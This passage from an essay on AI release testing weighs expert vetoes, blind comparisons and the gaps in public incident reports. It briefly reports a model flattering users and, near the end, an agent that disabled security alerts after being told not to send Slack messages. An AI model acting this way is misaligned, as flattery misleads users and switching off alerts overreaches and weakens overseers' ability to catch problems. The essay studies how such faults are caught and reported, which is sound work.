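Suppose a company tests 50 updates in a year, and 5 have a serious fault. Its experts object to 4 of those 5 and to 9 of the 45 good ones, so about 31% of their 13 objections are right. If every objection stops a release, the company prevents 4 bad launches and loses or delays 9 good ones. This is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than 2.25 times as much damage as holding back a good one. A bad launch probably does that much damage if the model encourages the worst impulses of hundreds of millions of users, but probably not if the update is a small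 change in formatting.

A veto also makes release decisions less consistent. One tester may object to a tone that another likes, and the same tester may be stricter after a scandal. Shankar and colleagues saw in their study of criteria drift that people often work out what they want only while they grade. Developers then can't tell what to fix, and a manager who wants to launch can dismiss the objection as a matter of taste.

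The company can avoid some of this by collecting impressions more carefully. It can show testers answers from the old and new versions without telling them which is which, and have them record a verdict before they learn the A/B results. If testers were choosing at random, at least 7 of 8 would pick the new version as the worse one only about 3.5% of the time. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Experts might prefer the flattering answer, as users did, but asking them which answer follows the company's written principles would add information that the A/B test lacks.

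An objection can also trigger a short hold instead of a final veto, while testers collect examples and the team turns them into a small test to run on both versions. In the GPT-4o case, a few days might have been enough to measure the rise in flattery behind the testers' impression that the model was "slightly off". Sometimes the team can't build a test in time, and somebody has to decide on impressions alone. OpenAI's commitment covers such cases, because it includes behaviour the company can't yet measure well.

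Expert testers would have been less useful for Claude Code. Anthropic's employees used the product, but many had a different version from the one customers had. Hands-on testing depends on its sample as much as any benchmark does, and an expert who tries a model for an afternoon won't notice a fault that appears only after an hour's break.

### What never becomes a case report

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts of what went wrong, and outsiders can check only parts of them. Anthropic, for example, traces the complaints about Claude Code to three changes, but its post doesn't give complaint rates before and after each fix. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether the three changes explain all of the decline in quality or only most of it.

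The public record also depends on which cases outsiders notice. OpenAI had to explain why it had withdrawn a model from hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had to answer weeks of complaints. GPT-6.1 Astra drew attention because people expected a launch, but most near misses stay private.

Suppose two companies each test 200 releases, 20 of which have a serious fault. The first company's tests stop 18 of the 20, and users discover the other 2. The second company's tests stop only 2, but the faults in the 18 that reach the public are subtle, and users notice just 2 of them. If both companies publish a candid report whenever users find a fault, each will publish two reports. Readers couldn't tell from these reports that the first company's tests catch 90% of serious faults and the second's catch 10%.

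OpenAI has begun to publish some cases that it finds internally, through its misalignment reporting framework. In one, a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Publishing such cases lets others see a few near misses and examine OpenAI's evidence and interpretations, but the company still chooses which cases to publish. To compare the two companies in the example, outsiders would need yearly counts of the releases that each one tested, held back and later withdrew, along with a search for faults that doesn't rely on user reports.
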